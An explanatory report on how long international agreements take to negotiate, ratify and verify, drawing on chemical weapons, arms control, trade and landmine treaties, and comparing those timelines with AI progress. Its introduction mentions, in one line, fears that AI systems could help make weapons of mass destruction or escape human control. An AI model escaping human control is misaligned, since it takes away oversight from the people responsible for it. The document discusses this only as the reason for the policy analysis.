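# How long international agreements take, and how that compares with the pace of AI

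## What has to happen before an international agreement takes effect?

An international agreement is a commitment between states. The strongest kind is a treaty, which is legally binding. To make one, states usually first agree to talk, then negotiate a text, sign it, win approval for it at home and, if the subject requires it, build a way to check that everyone complies. For an ambitious treaty, these steps can take decades in total.

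Artificial intelligence (AI) changes while diplomats negotiate a treaty on it. Many researchers and some governments fear that AI systems will become able to help people make weapons of mass destruction, to break into critical computer networks or to escape human control, and they want states to agree on limits before that happens. Limits that take effect after such systems exist may no longer achieve much, so it matters which steps take long and whether states can skip any.

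### From proposal to inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban on developing, producing, stockpiling and using toxic chemicals as weapons, went through every step. The proposal grew out of a gap in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states go on making and storing them. Talks on closing the gap began in 1968, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Negotiators took up biological weapons first, because many governments thought these had little military value, and finished a separate treaty on them in 1972 without any measures to verify it. Chemical weapons, which armies had used and still held, took longer.

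Before a treaty can be written, states need a mandate, the formal decision by which they authorise a body to discuss or negotiate it. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the mandate had to come from the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a forum of 40 states in the 1980s (it had other names before 1984, including the Committee on Disarmament). The conference decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. Bernauer's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) traced how slowly the mandate came. Until 1980, members discussed chemical weapons only in plenary meetings and informal consultations. In March of that year they set up a working group. Its task was to define the issues for negotiation, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC). The group existed for one session at a time, and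 the Committee on Disarmament recorded that members re-created it on 18 February 1982. A committee first received the task of working out the whole convention in 1984, and even then "except for its final drafting". Most delegations wanted to remove those words, but the United States refused and gave no public reason.

The delegates then negotiated by editing one shared document, which they called the "rolling text". Agreed wording appeared as plain text, rival versions in brackets, and objections in footnotes. The committee reported the latest draft after each session. By June 1992 it had settled most of the text, and members asked the committee's chairman to produce a complete draft. He explained the compromises in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), including some he had proposed himself where members had not reached consensus.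 The hardest points included checks on the civilian chemical industry and "challenge inspections", in which one party demands an inspection on another's territory.

Next, the negotiating states adopt the treaty, which fixes its wording. The conference adopted the convention on 3 September 1992, after 12 years of negotiations, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The UN General Assembly backed the text without a vote on 30 November, in a resolution with the same title as the convention.

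The figure of twelve years is open to some doubt because it depends on the starting date. Negotiation time runs from the start of formal talks to an agreed or signed text, so it depends heavily on which talks count as formal. Counting from the working group in 1980 gives twelve years, counting from the 1984 mandate gives eight, and counting from 1968 gives twenty-four. The chairman's note gives different dates, with discussion of a complete ban since 1961 and a formal mandate since 1983. Any comparison between treaties has the same problem.

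The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a state that signs subject to ratification does not yet take on the treaty's positive duties. It signals that it intends to join, and it must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state becomes fully bound when it ratifies the treaty. Even after parliament approves, ratification is complete only when the government deposits a formal document with the treaty's official keeper. The interval between signature and ratification gives a country time to approve the text and pass the laws it will need, and there is generally no time limit.

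A treaty usually enters into force, meaning it becomes binding on its parties, only after a set number of states have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature, according to the text reproduced in the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, and the convention took effect on 29 April 1997. A treaty can reach its legal threshold without the states that matter most to it. When Hungary ratified, neither of the two states that openly possessed chemical weapons had done so, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996). The United States ratified days before the treaty took effect, and Russia became a party in December 1997.

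An agreement can also be in force before anyone is able to detect a breach. Detection requires a verification system, meaning the declarations, inspections, instruments and staff that parties use to check whether others comply. A preparatory commission worked on procedures before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Leklem's *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* reports that the first conference of the parties, in May 1997, approved more than 70 decisions, most of which the commission had already made. The new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began its first inspection on 1 June, according to its *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (1997), though many parties were late with the declarations that inspectors needed.

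### Faster forms, and what they cost

Governments in a hurry can skip some of these steps. The simplest option is a political declaration, a joint statement that creates no legal duty. It needs no ratification and can take effect on the day leaders agree on the wording. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the 2024 Seoul Declaration, both on AI, are examples.

A political agreement can be specific. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme contained detailed limits and inspections, and its negotiators chose a political form to avoid the US Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026, *Signed but Not Sealed*). The United States withdrew in 2018. Leaders and their preferences change, and Haftel and Thompson (2011) argue in *Delayed Ratification* that ratification roots a promise in domestic institutions that outlast them. This protection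 is limited, since a state can usually leave a ratified treaty too, but it has to follow the treaty's withdrawal rules, which often require notice to the other parties.

The executive agreement falls between the two. In the United States, the president concludes it without the two-thirds vote, either on the president's own authority or with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, and it is as binding as a treaty under international law. The United States and the Soviet Union used this form in 1972 for a freeze on strategic missile launchers. Executive agreements rest on less domestic support than treaties. A president who acts alone has little power to change domestic law, and a successor can undo the agreement without anyone else's approval.

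International law itself does not require a separate ratification. The United Nations handbook describes "definitive signature", in which a state binds itself to a treaty just by signing it. This is common in treaties between two states but rare in those with more parties.

Under provisional application, a state starts to carry out a treaty before its own procedures are complete or before the treaty is in force. The International Law Commission's guide on the subject, in a United Nations volume, treats this as legally binding, but the state may end it at any time unless the treaty provides otherwise. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2013) records that Syria announced on 12 September 2013 that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, and deposited its accession (a one-step way of joining without prior signature) two days later. The convention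 formally bound Syria from 14 October, so provisional application saved about a month. This was possible because the inspectorate already existed and so did the treaty text, which provisional application always requires.

Syria's case also involved a UN Security Council order, which can bind countries without their consent. On 14 September, according to a United Nations (2013) chronology, Russia and the United States reached a framework agreement on removing the Syrian weapons, and on 27 September the Council made the plan binding. The UN Charter requires every member state to carry out the Council's decisions, so its fifteen members can bind all other member states without a signature or parliamentary vote. A decision needs nine votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain. This severely limits the Council's usefulness for AI, because the leading developers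 are in the United States and China, and either country can veto a decision. States outside the Council also resent rules they had no part in writing. Several objected in 2004, when the Council ordered every country to pass laws against weapons of mass destruction in private hands.

Finally, states can agree on the easy part first. They adopt a framework convention that contains general duties and sets up regular meetings, then add binding limits in later protocols. For the ozone layer, governments concluded the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987, then adopted a detailed procedure for dealing with non-compliance in 1992. The same approach took longer for climate change. The framework convention dates from 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions targets, from 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 2005. A framework gets governments meeting early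 but postpones the hardest negotiations. Each protocol then needs its own round of ratifications, and a party to the framework can refuse to ratify it.

### Where the time goes

Part of the delay comes from the calendar. The Conference on Disarmament met for around six months a year, from February to April and again from mid-June to about the end of August. Britain proposed year-round talks on chemical weapons in 1989, but Bernauer found no agreement on reforms of this sort. The convention also set a minimum of two years before entry into force, so even if 65 states had ratified at once, it could not have taken effect before 13 January 1995. The further 27 months it took were due only to slow ratification. Parliamentary sessions and elections also add delay, because a bill needs a sitting legislature and a new government may want to review what the last one signed.

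Much of the rest depends on political will. The chairman said in 1992 that agreement on chemical weapons had seemed within reach since the mid-1980s, but that a real sense of urgency had developed only in the past year. SIPRI attributes part of the earlier trouble to worsening East-West relations in the late 1970s, and credits the threat of chemical attack in the 1991 Gulf War with bringing the negotiators to a final text. Governments had come to want the treaty more, though the forum and its consensus rule had stayed the same.

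Procedural rules can give a single reluctant state more influence. In 1989 one Arab country kept Israel out of the chemical weapons committee. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after every state on a fixed list has ratified it, so any one of them can delay the treaty for all the others.

Political will also matters when countries ratify an agreement at home. Haftel and Thompson studied thousands of bilateral investment treaties and found that tougher legal requirements delay ratification, while broader political constraints on a leader do so only under some conditions. These findings may not carry over to security agreements, which deal with different issues and often involve more than two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied how many signatories of arms control agreements never ratify them, and found no significant link with how intrusive the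 verification was. They suspect domestic politics is the reason, but they base this on earlier literature and individual cases because their data do not measure it.

Technical work also takes time, even when everybody is willing. In February 1992 Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would have serious problems destroying its chemical weapons within the planned ten years. The chairman sent Russia a list of questions but had received no answers by June. He had to set the intermediate deadlines "with too little detailed knowledge" of Russia's difficulties. The draft therefore kept the ten-year limit but allowed a slower start and, in exceptional cases, an extension.

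In practice, the causes of delay are hard to tell apart. For years the delegates could not agree on whether to ban tear gas and similar police agents as a method of warfare, and the disputed passages stayed in brackets. This looked like a problem of definition, but the delegates came close to consensus in the last week before the chairman's note, which suggests that the chemistry had not been the main obstacle. The cause still matters because it determines what can shorten the delay. A shock can end political reluctance within weeks, a fixed timetable can be shortened only if states change their rules, and technical work needs money, specialists and an early start.

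### Arrival dates

Whether an agreement comes in time also depends on the arrival date, which is when AI reaches the level that the agreement was meant to precede. One always has to name the level, because AI that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus and AI that can run a whole AI research programme without people may arrive years apart. A treaty could take effect before one arrives but after the other.

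AI milestones can arrive earlier in two ways. In a uniform shift, every milestone comes the same number of months earlier. In a speed-up, AI progress is faster, so the gaps between milestones also shrink. Suppose a first milestone, which alarms governments into opening talks, is due in month 24, and the level of AI they want to prevent is due in month 48.

- Uniform shift of six months: the milestones come in months 18 and 42, and the gap stays at 24 months.
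- Speed-up to twice the pace: they come in months 12 and 24, and the gap falls to 12 months.

Talks that open at the first milestone and take 20 months would still finish in time after the shift, in month 38, but after the speed-up they would finish eight months late, in month 32. Talks that open today and take 45 months would have finished three months before the original date, but they would be late after either change.

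## How long do international agreements usually take?

Most statistics on negotiation time come from trade diplomacy, where talks of 20 or 45 months, as in the example above, would both be ordinary. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016) covers 198 negotiations since 1990 on preferential trade agreements, in which countries lower trade barriers for each other but not for everyone else. The average time from the start of talks to signature was 911.5 days, or 30 months. The median was about 645 days, or 21 months, because a few very long negotiations pull the average up. India and Sri Lanka signed after 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took 5,072 days, or nearly 14 years. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the cases vary, was 805 days, so using the average to predict the length of a single negotiation could easily produce an error of two years.

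Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, found a similar average of 28 months for 88 regional trade agreements between 1988 and 2009. They counted from when governments announced that they would hold talks to when leaders announced a deal, which is often weeks or months before the signing. The two samples cover overlapping years and probably share many agreements, so the second average is weaker confirmation of the first than it seems.

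The United States has negotiated faster than this with one partner at a time. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, examined 20 US bilateral trade deals. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), they took an average of a year and a half to agree, and more than three and a half years from the start of talks to implementation.

Figures for other subjects are harder to find. Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit group that works on intellectual property, reviewed successful treaty negotiations on subjects including copyright, patents and trade. It counted only the time spent negotiating the text, which was generally less than four years and in many cases less than two. Even this depends on what counts as the start. The Paris Convention of 1883, on patents and trademarks, took three years from the conference that first discussed a draft, and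 five from the congress that asked for one.

### More countries, longer talks

The clearest pattern in the trade data concerns the number of countries at the table. Moser and Rose list every worldwide round of trade talks held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO):

| Round | Started | Finished | Parties | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
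| Geneva | April 1947 | October 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | April 1949 | August 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | September 1950 | April 1951 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | January 1955 | May 1956 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | September 1960 | July 1962 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | May 1964 | June 1967 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | September 1973 | November 1979 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | September 1986 | April 1994 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | November 2001 | unfinished in 2012 | 153 | over 123 |

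Moser and Rose interpret this as rounds getting longer as the number of participants grew. That is broadly right, but Geneva II and Dillon each had 26 parties, fewer than Torquay, and took two to three times as long as Torquay did. The agenda also grew. The early rounds dealt mainly with tariffs, while the Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Nine rounds are too few to separate the effect of more parties from the effect of harder subjects.

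This is why Moser and Rose turned to regional agreements, where they had 88 cases. They estimated how various features change the hazard rate, which here is the chance that talks conclude in the next period if they have not concluded yet. Their model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline hazard shared by all negotiations, which may rise or fall as talks go on. Each x is a feature of the negotiation, and its β measures how strongly that feature affects the hazard. A feature with a negative β lowers the hazard, so the talks tend to last longer.

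In the model, doubling the number of partners lowers the hazard, the chance that talks conclude in any given month, by about 36%. The number of partners enters as a natural logarithm with a β of −0.642, so the hazard is multiplied by exp(−0.642 × ln 2), or about 0.64. Talks between countries from different world regions have about half the hazard of comparable talks within one region (β = −0.687, and exp(−0.687) ≈ 0.50).

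To see what this means in months, suppose two neighbouring countries have a 4% chance of concluding their talks each month. If that chance stayed constant, they would need 25 months on average (1 ÷ 0.04). With four countries from the same region, the monthly chance falls to about 2.6% and the average rises to 39 months. If the four come from different regions, the chance is 1.3% and the average is 78 months. These averages are only illustrative, because the real monthly chance changes over time.

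The estimates also have wide margins of error. Based on the standard errors, the 95% range is about 0.54 to 0.76 for doubling the partners and 0.33 to 0.77 for different regions. The direction of the effects is well supported, but their size is much less certain. Lechner and Wüthrich also found that talks with more members last longer, but they estimated that each additional member lengthens talks by only about 2%. Going from two countries to four would then add 4 or 5%, compared with 56% in the example above. Part of the gap arises because their model gives every extra member the same proportional effect, in a sample where one agreement has 91 members.

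The formula also doesn't work for very large groups. If two countries need 25 months, it gives about 350 months for the 123 parties of the Uruguay Round, which took 91 months. Countries cope with the size of large conferences by forming blocs, and a few delegations often settle the main points among themselves before the rest see a text.

Moser and Rose found that richer countries and countries more open to trade finish negotiations sooner. Doubling the partners' average ratio of trade to national income raises by about half the chance that ongoing talks conclude at any given time, and doubling income per person raises it by almost a fifth. They found no evidence that partners who already trade heavily with each other finish sooner, but the estimate is so imprecise that a large effect in either direction remains possible.

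### The content of the deal

How long an agreement will last seems to affect how long it takes to negotiate. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on different subjects in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* Agreements that had a fixed end date, or were short-term for other reasons, took half as long to negotiate as the rest.

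The idea they tested comes from bargaining theory. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) described cooperation between states as a game in two phases. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then have to enforce it against the temptation to cheat. The longer a deal will last, the more a country gains from slightly better terms, and the more reason it has to hold out for them. If the deal expires in five years, a poor clause does less harm and the country will have another chance to change it.

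This suggests that governments in a hurry over AI should write a short agreement and renew it, though adding an end date to a hard treaty might save much less than half the time, because countries do not choose end dates at random. They may prefer temporary deals for easy or minor matters, which would have gone quickly anyway. The use of fixed terms also varies by field, with more than 80% of economic agreements having one, compared with just over half of environmental agreements. Bearce and colleagues also note that fixed-term agreements are less durable.

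An agreement's ambition also affects how long it takes to negotiate, at least for some governments. Lechner and Wüthrich compared trade agreements on 152 design features, such as whether a deal opens education services to foreign firms. For each new agreement, they calculated the share of features on which members had to go beyond anything they had accepted before, averaged across subjects and members. Democracies negotiated faster when this share was low. At a share of 10%, the model predicts 789 days for a fairly democratic group (16 on a scale from 0 to 20) and 985 days for a less democratic one (10 on the scale). The advantage disappears at a share of 19%, which about 35% of the agreements exceeded. Their explanation is that elected leaders like to show voters a quick success, but become careful when voters cannot tell how a deal will affect them.

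The evidence for that turning point is weak, since the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, another study of political regimes and trade talks, links longer negotiations to domestic political constraints, which often grow as a country democratises. The two results are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear whether democracies are quick or slow to negotiate. Both studies associate deeper commitments with longer talks, though in Lechner and Wüthrich's model this holds only for fairly democratic groups.

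Negotiations seem to go faster when an agreement has escape clauses, which let a country suspend part of its obligations in an emergency, for example by raising a tariff when imports surge. Lechner and Wüthrich scored the available escapes on a scale from 0 to 5, and each extra point was associated with talks about 11% shorter. They scored the conditions on using those escapes from 0 to 6, and each extra point was associated with talks about 19% longer. Escape clauses could also speed up talks on a treaty on dangerous technology, but a clause that is easy to use might defeat the treaty's purpose.

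### From an agreed text to a treaty in force

Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* reports that 29 intellectual property treaties took an average of 4.13 years (median 3.56) to go from agreement to entry into force, while 21 treaties on other subjects took an average of 3.42 years (median 1.86). The intellectual property treaties were slower even though they typically needed only 5 ratifications, against 20 for the others, which suggests that a low threshold does not help much if few governments are keen to join.

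Data on environmental treaties give a fuller picture because they also include countries that did not ratify. Across 255 such treaties opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, a country had a 1.8% chance of ratifying in the year a treaty opened, and a 2.3% chance in each of the next two years if it had not already ratified. At those rates, about 6% of countries would have joined over those three years (1 − 0.982 × 0.977 × 0.977). From the fourth year after opening, the chance that a remaining country would ratify was around 1% a year, and after the fifteenth it was close to zero. Governments may not be losing interest over time, since the keenest countries ratify first and those left are increasingly the ones that never wanted to.

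The average treaty in this group had 3 ratifications after one year, 8 after two, 12 after three and 17 after five. At that pace, a treaty that needs 20 ratifications would take more than five years to take effect, far longer than the median of 1.86 years above. One likely reason is that the median covers only treaties that have taken effect, which leaves out unpopular ones that haven't.

By 2000, France and Germany had each ratified 132 of the 255 treaties, the United States 74 and China 50. Many of the treaties had a regional focus, such as pollution in the north-east Atlantic, so a low count does not prove that a country was reluctant to ratify. Still, an average over all countries is a poor guide to the United States and China, the two that matter most for AI.

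Research on arms control is thinner. According to *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, studies of who ratifies arms control treaties are very scarce and essentially limited to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, apart from those on treaties covering especially inhumane weapons. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, have since studied how long countries took to ratify disarmament treaties between 1976 and 2020. Countries were slower to join treaties that bind their parties strictly. They joined faster when a treaty had precise rules or delegated authority to an outside body, such as an inspectorate. Countries in a rivalry with another state took longer, and there was only weak evidence that alliances speed up ratification.

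The result on delegation is surprising, because governments often describe inspections as an intrusion. But it fits the earlier finding by Andersson Sundén and colleagues that, across 128 arms control agreements, intrusive verification had no significant link with the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified. Nor did procedures for compliance and disputes, or whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, perhaps because credible checks reassure the parties.

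This null result has limits. The analysis came out of a two-day research event, and the gap is concentrated in a handful of agreements, which leaves little variation to explain. The size of the gap also depends on the date of the count. In the database, it is 25% for the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapon sales between countries, and 28% for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In the more recent United Nations figures that Andersson Sundén and colleagues also give, it is about 17% and 22%. And a gap at one date does not measure speed, since two treaties can have the same gap after very different delays. Still, together with Onderco and Vignoli's result, the null result gives some reason to doubt that dropping inspections from an AI treaty would get it ratified sooner.

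### Failed and unfinished talks

Most of the negotiation times above are too short to be a guide for talks that are just starting, because they leave out talks that collapsed or were still going on. Moser and Rose counted only agreements that governments had signed and reported to the WTO, and Lechner and Wüthrich also counted only signed agreements. Knowledge Ecology International notes that every negotiation on its list succeeded.

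An average that counts only concluded agreements can be far too low. Suppose 100 negotiations begin in the same year, and each has a 10% chance of concluding in any year that it is still open. On average, they will take ten years to conclude. A researcher who checks after ten years will find about 65 agreements with an average negotiation time of only 4.6 years, because the 35 or so slowest negotiations are still open.

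The world trade rounds show the same effect. The eight completed rounds lasted 32 months on average. The Doha round had already lasted more than 123 months when Moser and Rose wrote, and including it raises the average to at least 42 months.

The bias can also create a false trend. In Lechner and Wüthrich's model, talks are nearly 4% shorter for each year later they start. This may be because diplomats have become faster, with more agreements to copy from, or because negotiations that began shortly before the data end could enter the sample only if they finished quickly.

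Statistical methods can account for unfinished talks if the data include them. For example, a negotiation that has run for six years without a result can be counted as lasting at least six years. The figures on the 255 environmental treaties were calculated this way for ratification, so they include countries that had still not ratified by 2000. Lechner and Wüthrich instead adjusted for some pairs of countries being more likely than others to start talks, but this does not correct for the absence of talks that started and failed.

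A smaller bias works in the other direction. Both teams dated the start of talks largely from news reports, and Moser and Rose left out some agreements because they could not find a starting date. Short, quiet negotiations may be the hardest to date, so the samples may miss some of them.

A deeper problem is that failed talks have no time to agreement, so a median leaves them out. A more useful figure would be the share of all talks that produce an agreement within, say, three years. Calculating it requires finding the failed talks, which the political scientist Paul Poast did for military alliances in his book *Arguing About Alliances* (2019). He collected negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European state and no more than five participants. Half of them failed, according to Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Roundtable XII-7*, a set of reviews of the book.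 If half of all trade talks failed too, the chance of an agreement within 21 months of starting would be about 25%, rather than the 50% suggested by the median among successful talks. Poast's failure rate can't be applied directly to AI, since his alliances come from a Europe without nuclear weapons or the United Nations, but it does show how many failures a list of treaties can leave out.

Scott Wolford, one of the reviewers, raises a related problem. Governments use what they already know to choose whom to negotiate with. If they avoid unreliable partners, nearly all talks will be between reliable ones, and reliability will seem to have no effect on success. The same could apply to treaty design. If governments never open talks on inspections they would refuse to ratify, existing treaties will show no link between inspections and ratification. This is another possible explanation for Andersson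 Sundén and colleagues' null result, and it is less encouraging for an AI treaty.

### Trade talks as a guide to security talks

The best data come from trade agreements, but an agreement to limit dangerous AI would have more in common with arms control. Fearon's model gives a reason to think that the trade evidence applies at least in part. In the model, treaties on arms, trade, finance and the environment all pose the same basic problem, because the parties must always settle on one of several possible deals before they can enforce it. The effect of the number of parties probably applies too, since more parties mean more interests to reconcile, whatever the subject.

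Other findings do not transfer from trade to security. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli, 2006) introduced a database of 170 agreements on several subjects, which records the length of the talks, the number of states and who made the first proposal. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) then analysed 168 negotiations. It found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks took longer on security but less time on other subjects. An effect estimated from trade data may therefore have the wrong sign for security, as well as the wrong size.

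Work on security agreements also starts well before formal negotiations. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and examined ten arms control treaties. In most cases, people had worked on definitions or possible verification methods for years, sometimes decades, before formal negotiations opened. They were preparing for a time when the major powers would be willing, without knowing when that would be. Formal negotiation time doesn't include this work. Bennett chose the ten treaties partly for their wide ratification and good compliance, so these findings come from successful treaties.

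Experience may matter more than any of these differences. Trade officials usually reuse wording from earlier agreements, and the groups in Lechner and Wüthrich's sample had already concluded about 11 per country on average. When at least one country was signing its first trade agreement, talks took about 64% longer. No government has yet signed a treaty that limits how capable AI systems may become, so all of them would be beginners. They could borrow procedures from arms control, but they would still have to agree on what to measure and where to set the limit.

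A binding agreement on advanced AI would probably take longer than the 28 to 30 months of an average trade deal, unless much of the text and the verification method were ready before the talks began. Talks between the United States and China would involve only two parties, which should shorten them, but the two countries are rivals from different regions, and neither is the weaker partner. Lechner and Wüthrich found that talks between a large economy and weaker countries were about 18% shorter, though the evidence was weak. Breaches are also easier to notice in trade, where exporters soon complain about an illegal tariff. A government can hide a weapons programme, or possibly a large AI training run, for much longer.

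## Why did some treaties take months and others decades?

The averages cover a wide range of negotiating times. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer went from its first negotiating session to signature in nine months, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost thirteen years. Comparing agreements that are similar in most respects gives some idea of why. Governments finished negotiating all ten agreements below, so this comparison also leaves out failed talks.

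| Agreement | Talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Months to signature | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 | 16 |
| New START (nuclear arms) | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 | 10 |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 14 | 15 |
| SALT I (nuclear arms) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 30 | 4 |
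| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | August 1995 | March 1998 | February 2005 | 31 | 83 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | not in force | 32 | over 360 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 35 | 20 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | May 2012 | April 2016 | November 2016 | 47 | 6 |
| INF Treaty (nuclear missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 72 | 6 |
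| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 154 | 51 |

The starting dates are again debatable. *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009) dates the main work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the end of July 1965, but the UN General Assembly had asked for such an agreement in 1961. According to a United Nations paper, the Conference on Disarmament had a test-ban committee from 1982, but its members disagreed about the mandate until August 1993. If counted from 1982, the test ban took 14 years rather than 32 months. The Montreal Protocol also took longer if one includes the ozone talks that began in 1982 and failed to produce limits in 1985.

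Long talks did not always lead to slow ratification. The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate but six months to enter into force, while the Kyoto Protocol took far longer to ratify than to negotiate.

### The same two rivals, forty years apart

SALT I and New START both limited the long-range nuclear forces of Washington and Moscow, but SALT I took 30 months to negotiate and New START took less than a year.

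In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union had no earlier agreement to copy. They disagreed about which weapons to discuss, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The Soviet Union wanted to count any weapon that could reach the other side's territory, which would have included American bombers in Europe but left out Soviet medium-range missiles aimed at America's allies. The United States wanted to count only intercontinental systems. The two forces were also hard to compare, because the Soviet Union was building more missiles while the United States was fitting several warheads on each of its own. Neither side would admit inspectors, so specialists had to find ways to check compliance from outside, mainly with satellites.

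By 2009 the United States and Russia had spent more than twenty years carrying out arms treaties with each other. Many of the delegates had inspected the other side's missile and bomber bases, and many of the Americans spoke Russian. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, said this experience "helped enormously with the pace of negotiation" (*Remarks of Assistant Secretary Rose Gottemoeller at the ACA Annual Meeting*, 2010).

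She was speaking shortly before the Senate took up her treaty, and other things had changed besides experience. Both presidents wanted better relations, and New START's warhead limit was a modest step, about 30% below the previous one. The delegations also had a deadline, because the old START treaty was due to expire on 5 December 2009. Collina's *START Stalls; Talks Continue* reports that they missed it.

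Experience was clearly not enough by itself. START I, signed in 1991, could build on two earlier rounds of talks and still took more than nine years. To see where the time went, it helps to split each negotiation at the point where leaders settled the outline of a deal:

| Treaty | Outline settled | Months before | Months from outline to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | May 1971 | 18 | 12 |
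| SALT II | November 1974 | 24 | 55 |
| INF Treaty | October 1986 | 58 | 14 |
| START I | October 1986 | 51 | 58 |
| New START | July 2009 | 2 | 9 |

The split involves some hindsight, and some outlines were firmer than others. New START's outline allowed the limit on missiles and bombers to fall anywhere between 500 and 1,100. Even so, the table suggests most of the time saved on New START was at the beginning. The presidents took about ten weeks to agree on what to limit, compared with a year and a half for SALT I.

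INF and START I are an even closer comparison, because both were outlined at the same summit in Reykjavik. The INF Treaty was signed 14 months later and START I almost five years later. In 1985 the two governments had agreed to treat medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence as linked. In February 1987 the Soviet Union offered a separate deal on medium-range missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, and the United States presented a full draft within a week. The two sides signed nine months later, even though the INF Treaty had stricter inspections than any earlier nuclear agreement. START I stayed tied to the dispute over missile defence until 1989, and it also had harder technical problems. A link to an unsolved dispute can therefore delay a treaty by years, while even a complicated text may take less than a year to draft.

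*Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations* (Sokov, 2025) gives another example of governments clearing away old disputes. Talks on conventional forces in Europe began in the 1970s and stayed deadlocked for about a decade. In the mid-1980s the parties negotiated a new mandate, and talks under it produced a treaty in 1990.

Negotiations can take years to begin. In January 1964, the United States proposed exploring a freeze on strategic weapons, almost six years before the SALT I talks began. By July 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to talk, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the opening by more than a year. During the talks, the Soviet force of land-based intercontinental missiles grew from around 1,000 to around 1,500, and the agreement froze launcher numbers at the higher level.

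### Landmines in two forums

Governments negotiated over landmines twice in the 1990s, first under a consensus rule and then without one. The first talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Experts began preparing changes to its mine rules in early 1994, and the parties agreed on them in May 1996. The new rules still let armies use anti-personnel mines, but the mines had to be detectable and many had to disable themselves after a time.

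Supporters of a complete ban met in Ottawa that October. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting every government to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, at a conference whose rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December. The United States had asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before some duties applied. The conference refused, and the United States did not join. It could have blocked the treaty if the rules had required consensus.

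The two sets of negotiations differed much more in content than in speed. The consensus talks took a little over two years, compared with about 14 months for the other negotiations, and never came close to a ban. The United States also tried in 1997 to start talks on a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, but its members could not agree on a mandate.

A later campaign on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, used the same method. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign's supporters committed to a shared goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. It counts 111 signatories to the resulting treaty, not including the United States, Russia or China.

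Neither case isolates the effect of voting. The new talks allowed voting, but they also had fewer disagreements to settle, because the states that left the consensus forum already wanted a ban. Those states might have agreed quickly by consensus too.

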